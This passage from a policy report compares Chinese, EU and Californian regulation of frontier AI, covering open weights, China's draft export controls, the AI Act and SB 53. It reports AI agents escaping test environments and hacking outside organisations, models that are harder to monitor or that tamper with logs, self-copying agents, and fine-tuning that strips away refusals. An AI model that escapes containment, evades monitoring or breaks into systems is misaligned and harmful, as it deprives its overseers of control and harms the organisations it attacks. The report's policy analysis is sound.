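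TC260 recruited drafters for a grading standard and brought the police and the emergency response team into a permanent working group, which it would have had little reason to do if the frameworks were only for show. But nothing on weapons or loss of control has become binding more than two years after version 1.0, which suggests that the frameworks don't reliably predict binding rules. Both facts fit the view of a guest on the ChinaTalk podcast episode *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, who said that Chinese leaders have raised AI safety as a subject they need to think through but haven't made up their minds about it.

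The frameworks are therefore a better guide to the subjects of future rules than to their timing. Rules on agent safety and risk grading will probably come next, since TC260 is already drafting standards on both. Tests for weapons knowledge will probably take longer unless an incident makes them urgent. According to AiSeek's summary, the economic planners announced safety standards for the whole life of AI systems in November 2026, which suggests that the leadership wants more than another catalogue of risks. The working group's revised standards plan will be a good early test of this. If the plan includes evaluations for dangerous capabilities and the CAC makes them part of filing, developers will have to disclose results that they can currently keep private.

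## Open model weights and the export controls proposed in 2026

China's filing system depends on providers, which are companies that run AI services, answer the CAC's questions and can switch the services off. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough computing power can run the model without a provider. Many of China's strongest models have published weights. People's Daily's *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026) cites an industry ministry figure of more than 10 billion downloads of Chinese open models worldwide.

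### A model without a provider

Suppose the developer in Hangzhou publishes the weights of its best model, and a criminal copies them to a rented server abroad. The copy lacks the filters, the logs that could reveal misuse, and the closable user accounts that the developer had on its own website. It keeps the refusals that the developer trained into the weights, but the criminal can weaken them by training the model a little further on examples in which it complies. The CAC can make the developer delete its download page, but that won't affect the criminal's copy or the copies on foreign websites.

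Further training is also one of the main legitimate uses of open models. People's Daily gives the example of SEA-LION v4, a model for Southeast Asian languages that a team in Singapore built on Alibaba's open Qwen. Forbidding modification would remove much of the benefit of openness, and a Chinese regulator has no authority over a team in Singapore.

Hardware requirements limit misuse to some extent. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that the most capable models can need millions of dollars' worth of equipment to run at full capacity. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to People's Daily Online's *国产开源大模型参数规模冲击新高度* (2026). At one byte per parameter, its weights would fill 2.8 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. But a well-funded gang can rent the machines, and hardware gets cheaper while the published weights stay available.

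Open weights also have advantages for safety. Outside researchers can examine an open model itself, and a hospital can use one to look for flaws in its own network without sending sensitive data to another company. TC260 acknowledges both the risks and the advantages in version 3.0 of its framework.

### What the rules in force ask of a publisher

As written, the AI rules don't require a developer to file just because it publishes model weights. The 2023 measures cover the use of generative AI to provide services to the mainland public. Weights generate nothing until someone runs them, so a developer that only posts them has a good argument that it provides no such service. If a start-up in Chengdu downloads the weights and uses them to offer a chatbot to the public, the start-up is the provider and has to file.

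The best counterargument is that the deep synthesis rule extends the filing duty to companies that supply the technology to other providers, which a developer whose weights run inside dozens of Chinese apps arguably does. But the clause suits a supplier that knows its customers, and a developer who posts weights may not know who uses them. Even if officials applied the clause, the only result would be an entry in the ordinary registry.

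A university group could therefore train a strong model, post it online without running a chatbot, and probably comply with all the AI rules without contacting the CAC. Only the general laws on data and network security would apply.

Most of the well-known developers of open models also run public chatbots, so the CAC knows them. But the filing covers the chatbot with its safeguards, which the model may soon lack once it is downloaded. The 2023 measures also do not require a developer to finish filing its chatbot before it publishes the model.

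The government may not need a rule to prevent a release. Webster argues that it could certainly stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, "whether through legal or other means", and concludes that officials did not consider the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. That conclusion is probably right, but it is limited evidence that the releases were safe, because officials can only weigh risks they know about and nobody had to show them the results of dangerous-capability tests.

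Webster also gives reasons for Beijing to tolerate open releases. They put Chinese technology into products around the world, help start-ups attract investors and staff, and undercut expensive American models. They also suit companies that have too few chips to serve every user themselves. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will end this tolerance, because the state already watches the Chinese internet closely and the models' weights reflect some political training. A cyber threat to Chinese interests seems more likely to end it. Xi Jinping endorsed both openness and control in a July 2026 speech, and Webster thinks the government has not yet decided how to balance them.

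### Announcement No. 48

On 16 October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and Ministry of Science and Technology announced two measures in *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026). The first is a draft revision of China's catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or restricted, which isn't binding until the ministries adopt it. The second is an interim registration duty, which took effect the same day and lasts until the revised catalogue comes into force.

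The draft would add 40 technologies to the catalogue: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. It would prohibit the export of 14 of these and restrict the export of the other 26. In CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), a translation of the previous edition, the translator explains that prohibited technologies may not leave China under any circumstances, while restricted ones go through a review governed by other laws. Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) says exporting a restricted technology would require a licence.

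The table gives the main AI entries as reported in two sources. Wallstreetcn's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026) reprints the commerce ministry's questions and answers, and South Reviews' magazine article *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (2026) goes through the technical limits.

| Subject | Export prohibited | Export restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Large models | Models that provide services after training on China's "core data" | Models that do so after training on "important data"; core technology of models that meet any of three tests |
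| Agents | High-performance agents mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Agents above set levels of planning, coordination or tool use |
| Hacking | AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code | AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities |
| Chips and computing clusters | None | Some technologies |

"Core" and "important" are grades in China's data law, and core data is the more sensitive of the two.

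The entries on hacking come closest to describing a dangerous capability, but it isn't clear how they apply to a general model. Any model that writes good software can also write malicious software. If officials treated that ability as the prohibited technology, they would have to ban the release of every strong coding model, which would fit poorly with the ministry's promise to encourage open source. They more likely mean tools built for hacking. A general model with the same ability would then fall under the three tests for large models, none of which measures hacking ability.

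Interim registration applies when an exporter transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under the control of a foreign owner. The commerce ministry can add other cases by notice. Registration also covers exports that had begun but not finished by 16 October. The exporter must give details of itself, the recipient, the destination, the technology and its use, and the expected value of the deal. The announcement mentions no safety test among these requirements. Exporters decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list, according to the ministry's answers in Wallstreetcn.

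The public could comment until 15 November. On 21 November People's Daily published its long article praising open models, which quoted one of the CAC's deputy heads among other officials and did not mention the catalogue. Until the ministries put a revised version into force, the thresholds remain a proposal and only the registration is binding.

### The three tests for large models

South Reviews lists three tests, and a model that meets any one of them would fall under the restrictions:

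1. its training used at least 10^26 operations (FLOP);
2. it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
3. its capability is at a leading level worldwide, meaning among the top ten.

Size and training compute may sound like two measures of the same thing, but they can differ greatly. Most very large models now use a "mixture of experts" design, in which each token passes through only a small part of the network. The parameters in that part are the active ones. A common estimate of training compute is

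compute = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations the computer does per active parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes roughly two (a multiplication and an addition), and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

A hypothetical model with 3 trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active, trained on 40 trillion tokens would use an estimated 6 × (5 × 10^10) × (4 × 10^13), or 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. It easily passes the parameter test but reaches only 12% of the compute threshold of 10^26. It would exceed the European Union's threshold of 10^25, but not California's, which is also 10^26. Reaching 10^26 with the same design would require about 333 trillion training tokens, more than eight times as many.

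| Illustrative model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Tests met |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very large, sparse | 3 trillion | 50 billion | 40 trillion | 1.2 × 10^25 | Parameters |
| Smaller, all parameters active | 500 billion | 500 billion | 40 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | Compute |
| Sparse, kept under the limit | 1.9 trillion | 50 billion | 40 trillion | 1.2 × 10^25 | Neither |

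The first and third models would probably be about equally capable, since they use the same compute and have the same number of active parameters, but only the first would be restricted because of its size. A developer could avoid the parameter test by reducing its next model to 1.9 trillion parameters, with little loss of capability.

The formula also covers only ordinary training on text. Developers now do much more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from the results, and a regulator may or may not count the operations this adds. Some developers also train on the outputs of a stronger model, which can give their own model abilities that took another company far more compute to produce.

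The third test can cover models that the other two miss. South Reviews reports that DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, which is below the limit, but ranks in the global top ten. Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all have more than 2 trillion. The restrictions would not apply to DeepSeek-V4-Pro or the open versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, because these are already public. They would apply to ERNIE 5.0, because Baidu has kept it closed.

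A ranking is a poor measure of danger, however, because it only compares models with each other. All of the top ten models could be capable of helping a novice build a weapon, or none of them could. A model can also drop to eleventh place because its competitors improve, without becoming any safer. Which models make the top ten would also depend on whose ranking is used and on what date, and developers can tune a model for a particular benchmark.

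The limits for agents concern ability more directly. According to South Reviews, an agent can qualify through its planning if it can divide a task into a chain of at least 20 steps, with 80% accuracy in doing so and a 90% success rate on the steps. It can also qualify by coordinating at least 60 agents at once or by using at least 200 outside tools, again with minimum scores. These abilities matter for cyberattacks and for loss of control. The levels are also less demanding than they sound, because an agent with a 90% success rate would complete all 20 steps without an error only about 12% of the time (0.9^20) if the steps succeeded or failed independently.

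### What the draft would leave alone

The controls would apply to technology that leaves China, so a developer could train a model with 10^27 FLOP, use it in its own laboratory and offer it to every company in Shanghai without exporting anything. The ministry's answers in Wallstreetcn show that whether the controls apply also depends on how the model reaches a foreign user.

| Route abroad for a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
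|---|---|
| Weights the developer has already published | Outside the controls |
| New publication of weights | Automatic licence |
| API, app, website or online software service | Outside the controls |
| Lightweight version on a user's device | Outside the controls |
| Deployment in the developer's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence available |
| Other local deployment abroad | Inside the controls |

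Exempting APIs makes some sense for safety, because the developer keeps the weights, can monitor how customers use the model, and can cut off someone who is attacking a hospital. But the draft doesn't require the developer to monitor customers or cut them off, and the 2023 measures don't cover a service that only people outside China can use. Neither set of rules may therefore apply when a user in Jakarta gets help with an attack from a Chinese API.

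The treatment of open weights is harder to defend on safety grounds. Selling a model to one foreign company for use on its own servers would need a review, while releasing the same model's weights openly would need only an automatic licence, which the ministry says would be issued more or less on application. Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) also reports that future open releases would qualify for automatic licensing. The ministry could attach conditions to the foreign company's use of the model, because the company is identified and has a contract, but it can't attach conditions to a download.

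Still, an automatic licence would be worth having. With one, a ministry would learn that a developer was about to publish a very large model before the weights became impossible to recall. The existing AI rules don't guarantee even that notice. The ministry could later require test results with each application, or stop granting automatic licences to models that score too high on hacking tests. It would need outside help to judge the results.

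The export controls are least suited to loss of control. If an agent copied itself from Hangzhou to a server in Singapore, it would have left China, but there would be no exporter to apply for a licence. The limits on agents might slow the spread of systems capable of this, but would not restrict the same systems inside the laboratory.

### A safety measure or a trade measure

The commerce ministry's first reason for controlling AI is safety. In its answers, it warns that technology for generating malicious code could help attackers break into critical infrastructure and military systems, and could reach "non-state actors". It says the controls should keep AI under human control, and wants international cooperation against the spread of AI technology and loss of control. These concerns are much closer to those of AI safety researchers than anything in the filing rules.

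Many commentators see a different purpose. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes the draft as the latest attempt to limit transfers of tools Beijing considers vital to national security and to competing with the United States. Token Runner calls it China's answer to the American chip controls that began in 2022. Chinese analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) speak of preventing the outflow of core technologies. The ministry, however, says the revision is routine and targets no country.

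South Reviews traces the controls partly to Manus, an AI agent that became famous in early 2025. The company moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore that summer, and in December Meta announced it would buy the company for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese ministries began an investigation within two weeks. In April 2026 the office that reviews foreign investment prohibited the deal, and in August Manus said it was independent again. The interim registration covers any change to a foreign owner, so the government would now hear about a similar sale in advance, though keeping a successful company Chinese has little to do with whether its agent is dangerous.

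The text of the proposal also supports reading it as a trade measure. It puts large models in the same announcement as methods for making solar cells. The ministry promises to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are outdated or no longer advanced, although an outdated hacking tool can still shut down a hospital. The favourable treatment of open releases makes little sense if the main fear is that a terrorist will obtain a model, but it does make sense if the aim is to control who owns and profits from Chinese technology as it spreads around the world.

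Commercial motives alone don't explain the draft either. It bans the export of tools for malicious code outright, which is the strictest treatment in the catalogue, and the ministry could have protected Chinese companies' profits without that ban. Trade and national security probably shaped most of the draft, while concern about misuse shaped a few entries. The draft's value for preventing catastrophes doesn't depend entirely on the motive. A licence requirement created to stop a company takeover could also stop a dangerous transfer, if the officials who grant licences ask about danger.

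### How four developers released their models

Z.ai released its model GLM-5.3 in stages, and EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reported the publication of its weights on 22 October, six days after the ministries' announcement. Staging makes particular sense for open models because, while only the developer hosts a model, it can watch for misuse, let others test the model and still withdraw it. How much this protects anyone depends on whether the developer has decided beforehand which findings would make it withhold the weights; if it hasn't, staging may only delay their release.

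Moonshot said it removed cyber data from Kimi K3.1 Pro before publishing the weights. This should last longer than trained refusals, because a user who wants the ability back has to supply the missing knowledge as well as remove any refusals. But someone with the weights, a collection of exploits and enough computing power can restore the ability with further training, and a model that is good at programming in general already has much of what it needs. The removal may also make the model less useful to defenders, who rely on much of the same knowledge.

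DeepSeek and MiniMax provide the first evidence of how the interim registration works. By 23 October, at most a week after the duty to register began, both had registered and then completed open releases and licensing for use abroad, according to Jiemian News' *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026) and ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026). The speed probably reassured companies that feared an end to open source. It also left very little time to test the models for dangerous capabilities, if officials wanted to.

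In November Moonshot published the full weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which People's Daily calls the largest open model in the world. It must therefore be at least as large as Kimi K3, which puts it well above the proposed limit of 2 trillion parameters. Under the draft, a release like this would require a licence, and the ministry has already said it would grant one almost immediately.

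## How the European Union and California regulate the same risks

When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, European law may have required it to find out whether the model could help someone build a weapon, but no Chinese rule did. The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that places a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, and requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them for large-scale risks. California passed a law on the same risks in 2025, but the United States had no federal statute on them as of December 2026.

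### The EU's chapter on general-purpose models

Most of the AI Act regulates uses of AI, such as software that screens job applicants. A separate chapter regulates general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks and which other companies can build into their products. According to the European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language. All developers of such models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

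The stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* covers risks specific to the most advanced capabilities that could spread widely, including harm to public health, safety and security. Under Article 51, reprinted with the 2026 amendments in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, the law presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission, the EU's executive body, can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel.

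The EU's rules don't depend on parameter count, so cutting a model to 1.9 trillion parameters to avoid China's proposed export controls would not reduce a developer's duties under European law. Publishing the weights would not help either, because although developers of open models are exempt from some documentation duties, the exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will reach it, according to the text in DATUREX's *Art. 52 AI Act*. Developers usually know in advance that they will reach it, because large training runs need months of planning and reserved computers. If the developer in Hangzhou planned to use 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model for the German market, it might have to notify the Commission before training began. It could argue that its model exceptionally poses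 no systemic risk, but it would have to give reasons. China's AI rules do not require it to tell the Chinese government anything before training.

Article 55 then imposes four duties. The developer must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, release or use;
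- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, "without undue delay";
- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack.

The first two create a duty, absent from Chinese rules, to look for dangers. The European Commission's announcement *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) mentions chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control and offensive hacking.

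### The Code of Practice

A voluntary Code of Practice from 2025 contains the details, and its safety and security chapter applies only to developers of models with systemic risk. Most of the relevant developers have signed the code, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. A developer that doesn't sign must show the Commission that it complies in another adequate way.

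Under the chapter, a signatory first writes a framework that describes levels of risk, the capabilities that would put a model at each level, and the safeguards each level requires. For each model, it identifies the systemic risks, which must include weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It runs evaluations designed to bring out the model's full abilities and compares the results with the criteria in its framework. If it finds a risk unacceptable, it must reduce the risk before going ahead or hold the model back.

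The signatory also sends the AI Office a report on the model around the time of release, with the evaluation results and why it considers the risks acceptable. Independent outsiders normally have to evaluate the model too. The code allows exceptions, for instance when the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or when the developer can't find a qualified evaluator. This procedure resembles the frontier safety policy that Zhang and colleagues propose for China.

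The code also sets deadlines for incident reports. A signatory has two days to send a first report if its model contributed to a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Such a breach includes a model copying its own weights to an outside server. Under TC260's emergency guidelines, the same incident might count as minor and need no immediate report if it had done no visible damage.

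### What the EU delayed in 2026

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the duties for "high-risk" uses. These duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI that forms part of regulated products such as lifts. The stated reasons include late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. Pearce, a lawyer at K&L Gates, points out that the provisions on general-purpose models kept their schedule. News reports nonetheless often described the amendment as a delay of the whole law.

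The amendments affected the Code of Practice slightly. The Commission lost the power to approve a code through a formal implementing act, and it now publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate. According to the preamble, following a code doesn't create a legal presumption of compliance, so a developer that signs and follows the code could still have to defend its evaluations.

The amendments gave the AI Office more power in another respect. It now has sole responsibility for most AI systems built by the same company as the underlying model, which would include a developer's own chatbot. For those systems, it can inspect premises in the EU, copy records and question staff.

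### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models on the market before August 2025 must comply by August 2027.

The European Commission prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues. If these fail, it can demand information and get access to a model to evaluate it. Under *Article 93*, it can then request safeguards, or tell the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the limit would be €600 million.

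The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began, Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

Two incidents from the summer soon became the main test. An OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) says both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily, but the office reportedly found them insufficient and sent formal requests. In November the Commission asked for more information, including the number of incidents, how they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. *The EU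 AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) says the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. On 5 December Yicai cited reports that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as that month.

Fines will probably take longer. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* compares the AI Office's position with the Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months and later against several other platforms, but none of these cases led to a fine in the first year. Even so, within four months of getting its powers, the AI Office was asking developers how they contain their models. The published Chinese enforcement cases include nothing similar.

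### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, is much shorter than the AI Act and has no rules on job applications, credit scores or toys. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The account below describes the law as signed.

California's *SB 53* defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, including the compute used for later fine-tuning. A company becomes a frontier developer when it begins to train such a model, so the law can apply even if the company never sells the model or offers it to the public. The heaviest duties apply to large frontier developers, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

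The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must provide expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user.

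Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) identifies four main duties.

A large developer must publish a framework on its website describing how it tests for catastrophic capabilities, which thresholds it uses, what safeguards it applies and how it protects its model weights. It may change the framework, but it must publish the change and its reasons within 30 days. A company could therefore still abandon a promise to pause development, as Anthropic did in February 2026, but it would have to do so publicly.

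A developer must publish basic information about a new frontier model by the time it releases the model. A large developer must also publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

**Summaries on internal use.** Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models in-house, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Their frameworks must also address the risk that a model used in-house will get around the company's oversight. If the Hangzhou developer were a large developer under Californian law, these duties would cover its coding agent, which China's generative AI measures exempt.

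Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

SB 53 also protects whistleblowers who warn of a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Their warnings could give a regulator information that an internal summary leaves out. But the main protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who saw a model tampering with its logs might not qualify. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, attributes the narrow eligibility to late amendments.

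The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can seek it. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large, and less than the highest fine under China's Cybersecurity Law, although that law punishes different conduct. A developer can be fined for breaking its own framework as well as for failing to publish one, so a voluntary promise becomes enforceable once it is in the framework. But this also gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep the framework vague.

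GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), first published by the Carnegie Endowment, explains SB 53 as a response to the dilemma that legislators may lock in poor rules if they act early and leave people exposed if they wait. The law lets companies design their own precautions, requires them to disclose evidence and gives officials some means to check it. On this view, much of the law's value lies in what later legislators can learn from it.

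### Escapes during testing

The summer's incidents show how the EU and California laws apply to a model that has escaped from its developer's test environment, which is a hard case for both.

SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI hack, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), probably because of how the law defines a critical safety incident. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and breaking into a software platform normally causes neither. A model deceiving its developer to defeat controls also counts, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A model could therefore do almost exactly what legislators feared without triggering a report, as long as nobody got hurt.

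State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and an earlier, stricter bill that Newsom vetoed, has called the narrower coverage a mistake. In August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

The EU's difficulty is instead that the Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51* excludes models used for these purposes before release. Lawyers quoted by Constantin argue that the AI Office therefore has no authority over the test incidents. But Article 55 expressly includes risks that stem from a model's development, and developers must notify the Commission before training ends. These provisions would make little sense if the duties began only on release. The exemption was also presumably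 meant for contained experiments, and an experiment is no longer contained once an agent hacks another company.

The rules are similarly unclear about internal use. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the duties can apply to a model used only in-house if the internal process is essential to a product or service for others, or affects the rights of people in the EU. An agent that writes most of a company's commercial software might meet this test, but one that only helps researchers design the next model might not, even though it could have more opportunity to escape.

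If an AI agent escaped from an in-house test in Hangzhou and broke into other systems, China's general cybersecurity and criminal laws would cover the intrusion, but none of its AI rules would have required the developer to assess the danger beforehand.

### The three systems compared

The table applies the four questions from the start to binding rules, and adds penalties and enforcement.

| | China | European Union | California |
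|---|---|---|---|
| Does it cover the model? | Mainly through services offered to the mainland public | Above 10^25 FLOP or by designation; pre-release testing and some internal use disputed | Above 10^26 FLOP, from the start of training; heaviest duties only above $500 million in revenue |
| Does the regulator learn of the danger? | Sees content tests; no duty to disclose tests of dangerous capabilities | Receives notifications and incident reports; can demand documents and access to the model | Receives summaries on internal use and reports of a narrow class of incidents |
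| Can it act before harm is done? | Can keep a public service offline until satisfied | No approval before release; can require safeguards, restriction or recall | No approval before release and no power of recall |
| Must the developer look? | For listed content risks | Yes, for systemic risks including weapons and loss of control | Large developers must assess catastrophic risk under a framework they write themselves |
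| Maximum fine | 10 million yuan for the gravest network security failures | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |
| Enforcement by early December 2026 | Thousands of actions on content, labels and missing filings; no published case on a dangerous capability | Formal information requests; investigations of two companies reportedly planned | The OpenAI hack fell outside the law |

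China's advantage, in the third row, is that in practice a developer needs the CAC's acceptance before it opens a chatbot to the mainland public. In Europe and California, a developer can release a model on its own judgement. The Commission can order a recall afterwards, but this would do little to contain a model whose weights have been published. A European official who read an alarming evaluation a week after an open release would have much more information than a CAC official, but almost no way to act on it.

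The Western laws also depend heavily on developers' honesty and skill. The company chooses many of its own tests, judges the results and writes most of what the regulator reads. A developer that tested its model with too little time or poor tools could truthfully report finding no dangerous ability. The Future Society and other groups complain in an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about compute and evaluation results. The AI Office has the legal power to run its own evaluations and a panel of 60 independent experts to advise it. California's emergency office receives summaries and would find it much harder to tell a careful assessment from a careless one.

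Combining the two approaches would work better than using either alone. European-style evaluations would give the CAC useful evidence to examine before it accepts a filing, and a Chinese-style hold on release would give the AI Office time to read the evaluations it receives. Neither measure would settle what to do about models that a company never releases.

### Breadth of the law and the object it regulates

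The history of the EU's AI Act is evidence against the view, often drawn from contrasting Europe's broad law with China's narrow rules, that catastrophic risk requires a horizontal law. The Commission's first draft, from April 2021, was already horizontal, but it had no chapter on general-purpose models and sorted AI systems mainly by intended purpose. A program for grading exams would have been high-risk, while a general model that could also explain how to grow a pathogen had no obvious place in the scheme, because nobody had built it for that purpose. Legislators added rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations that led to the 2024 law.

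California's SB 53 covers a handful of companies and a short list of extreme harms, so it is narrower than most Chinese AI rules. But it applies to companies' internal use of their models and requires large developers to assess risks from weapons and loss of control.

| | Duties depend mainly on a use or public service | Duties depend on the model or its developer |
|---|---|---|
| **Broad law** | EU draft of 2021 | AI Act of 2024, in its model chapter |
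| **Narrow law** | China's generative AI measures | SB 53 |

The two laws in the right-hand column deal directly with catastrophic risk, and the two in the left-hand column mostly don't. Four examples can't prove a general rule, but the pattern makes sense, because a dangerous ability belongs to the model and only the developer can test for it early. A duty that applies only to public services begins after the model exists and doesn't cover its use inside the laboratory. A Chinese rule of a few pages on "models above a certain capability", with duties from the start of training, could therefore do more to reduce these risks than a long general law that regulated only applications.

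How well a law covers these risks depends on when its duties begin and how it defines harm, as well as on what it regulates. The AI Act has a chapter on models, but many of its provisions depend on a model being placed on the market, so lawyers can dispute whether it covers a model's escape during testing. SB 53's duties start earlier, but it defines incidents too narrowly.

There are good arguments for a broad law. It can create a permanent regulator with staff, powers and a budget, which can act when a new product fits none of the existing categories. California's emergency office has no comparable authority, and the state legislature would have to amend SB 53 to cover a new kind of incident. Breadth can also help politically. When ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the EU was already negotiating a broad AI bill. The draft did not address frontier models, but adding a chapter on them was probably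 easier than starting a separate law.

But a broad law still leaves gaps where its definitions don't apply, and more interest groups have a stake in negotiating it. In 2026 the EU reopened the AI Act, largely because of problems with the rules for high-risk uses. It left the schedule for the chapter on general-purpose AI models unchanged, though a different majority might have delayed the whole Act.

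A more serious objection to model-based laws concerns training compute, which both Western laws use to decide which models count. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. If the compute needed for an ability falls by a factor of *r* each year, an ability that takes *C* operations today will fall to a threshold *T* after

log(*C* / *T*) / log(*r*) years

Suppose *r* is 3 and a model needs 3 × 10^26 FLOP today to guide a novice through making a pathogen. A new model with the same ability would need only 10^26 FLOP, California's threshold, after one year and 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, after about 3.1 years. After that, a developer could build it without triggering either law through compute alone. Thresholds can also become too low. As computing gets cheaper, many models may exceed them without being close to the frontier, and regulators may spend their time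 on models that pose little danger.

The EU can adapt its rules more easily than California can. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, change the threshold without a new law and add benchmarks. A recital in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V* calls for adjusting the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. In California, the Department of Technology will recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027, but the legislature has to adopt them. California also requires a safety framework only from developers with revenue above $500 million, so a well-funded start-up could train a model far above 10^26 FLOP without one. The start-up would still have to report incidents and publish basic information at release.

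Compute is still useful as an early signal because developers know roughly how much they will use before they know what the model can do. A regulator could use compute to decide which developers must notify it and run tests, then base the stricter duties on the results. A smaller model that did well on a hacking test would then need the same safeguards as a large one.

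## Step-by-step rules or a general AI law

China could impose duties on frontier developers through another technology-specific rule or through a general AI law. The government has talked about a general law since 2023, while regulators have kept writing narrow rules. Chinese scholars disagree about how long regulators should continue this approach.

### The case for small steps

Zhang Linghan, the law professor who defended the labelling measures, argued for the present method in China Daily in April 2026, saying that small, fast rules let governance keep pace with the technology. In Zhang's view, good governance may depend less on "a unified grand design" than on responding to new risks, trying out tools and improving them. Zhang also calls the present method a transition towards a more comprehensive framework.

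Two other scholars gave their reasons in an interview with the newspaper Legal Daily, which appeared in English as China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026). Dai Xin, deputy dean of Peking University's law school, pointed out that regulators could reuse tools they had developed for social media, online games and e-commerce to govern AI. Zhi Zhenfeng, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), argued that industries use AI in such different ways that separate rules fit them better. A law that tried to cover everything might become a set of empty principles. Meanwhile, court cases and local experiments can show national legislators what works.

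Regulators' advisers also learn from each rule. Shi Lin, of the government-affiliated institute CAICT, led an industry alliance's committee that studied recommendation algorithms and deepfakes for the CAC in 2019. Sheehan notes that by September 2023 Shi was leading the alliance's new committee on AI safety and security, which previewed a risk management framework that December.

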